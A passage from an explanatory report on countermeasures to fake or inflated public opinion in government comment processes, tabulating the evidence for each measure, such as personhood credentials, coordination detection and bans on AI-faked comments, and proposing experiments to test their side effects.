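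Elected officials may not want to give up counting, either. They care about how many people are angry as well as how good the arguments are, and the number of real people who are angry is some evidence of how the next election will go.

### What anyone has tested

The evidence for these measures is very uneven. For each one, the table lists a case where it would probably have helped and a case it would have missed.

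| Measure | Best evidence so far | Would probably have helped with | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing true poll figures | Randomised experiments, mostly on climate | Any false impression of a majority | People's own beliefs |
| Showing an account's origin | One large study of X, without random assignment | Foreign accounts posing as American | Campaigns run from within the country |
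| Detecting coordination | Tests with planted fakes; good on loud campaigns, poor on quiet ones | The template comments of 2017 | "Michael Chen", a single persona |
| Personhood credentials | No test against fake opinion | 7.7 million comments from one teenager | Paid influencers |
| Banning AI-faked comments | None; California's law is new | Forged letters, if AI wrote them | Copied form letters |
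| Naming sponsors | None on paid posts about AI | Build American AI, Urban Legend | The China-linked accounts |
| Cutting revenue, and an observatory | None | Pages run for profit; duplicate reports | Campaigns with their own budget |
| Reading comments for content | A few pilots, with no comparison group | 20,000 emails on one argument | Invented experiences |

A measure can work even if no study has tested it. A limit of one comment per credential would obviously have stopped one person from filing millions. The open questions are about side effects, such as how many real people would not comment, and experiments could answer them. An agency could require a credential for a randomly chosen half of its consultations and compare who comments with and without the requirement. It could also give some officials a count of the letters and others a list of the arguments, then ask both groups to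 guess what a random poll of residents would find.
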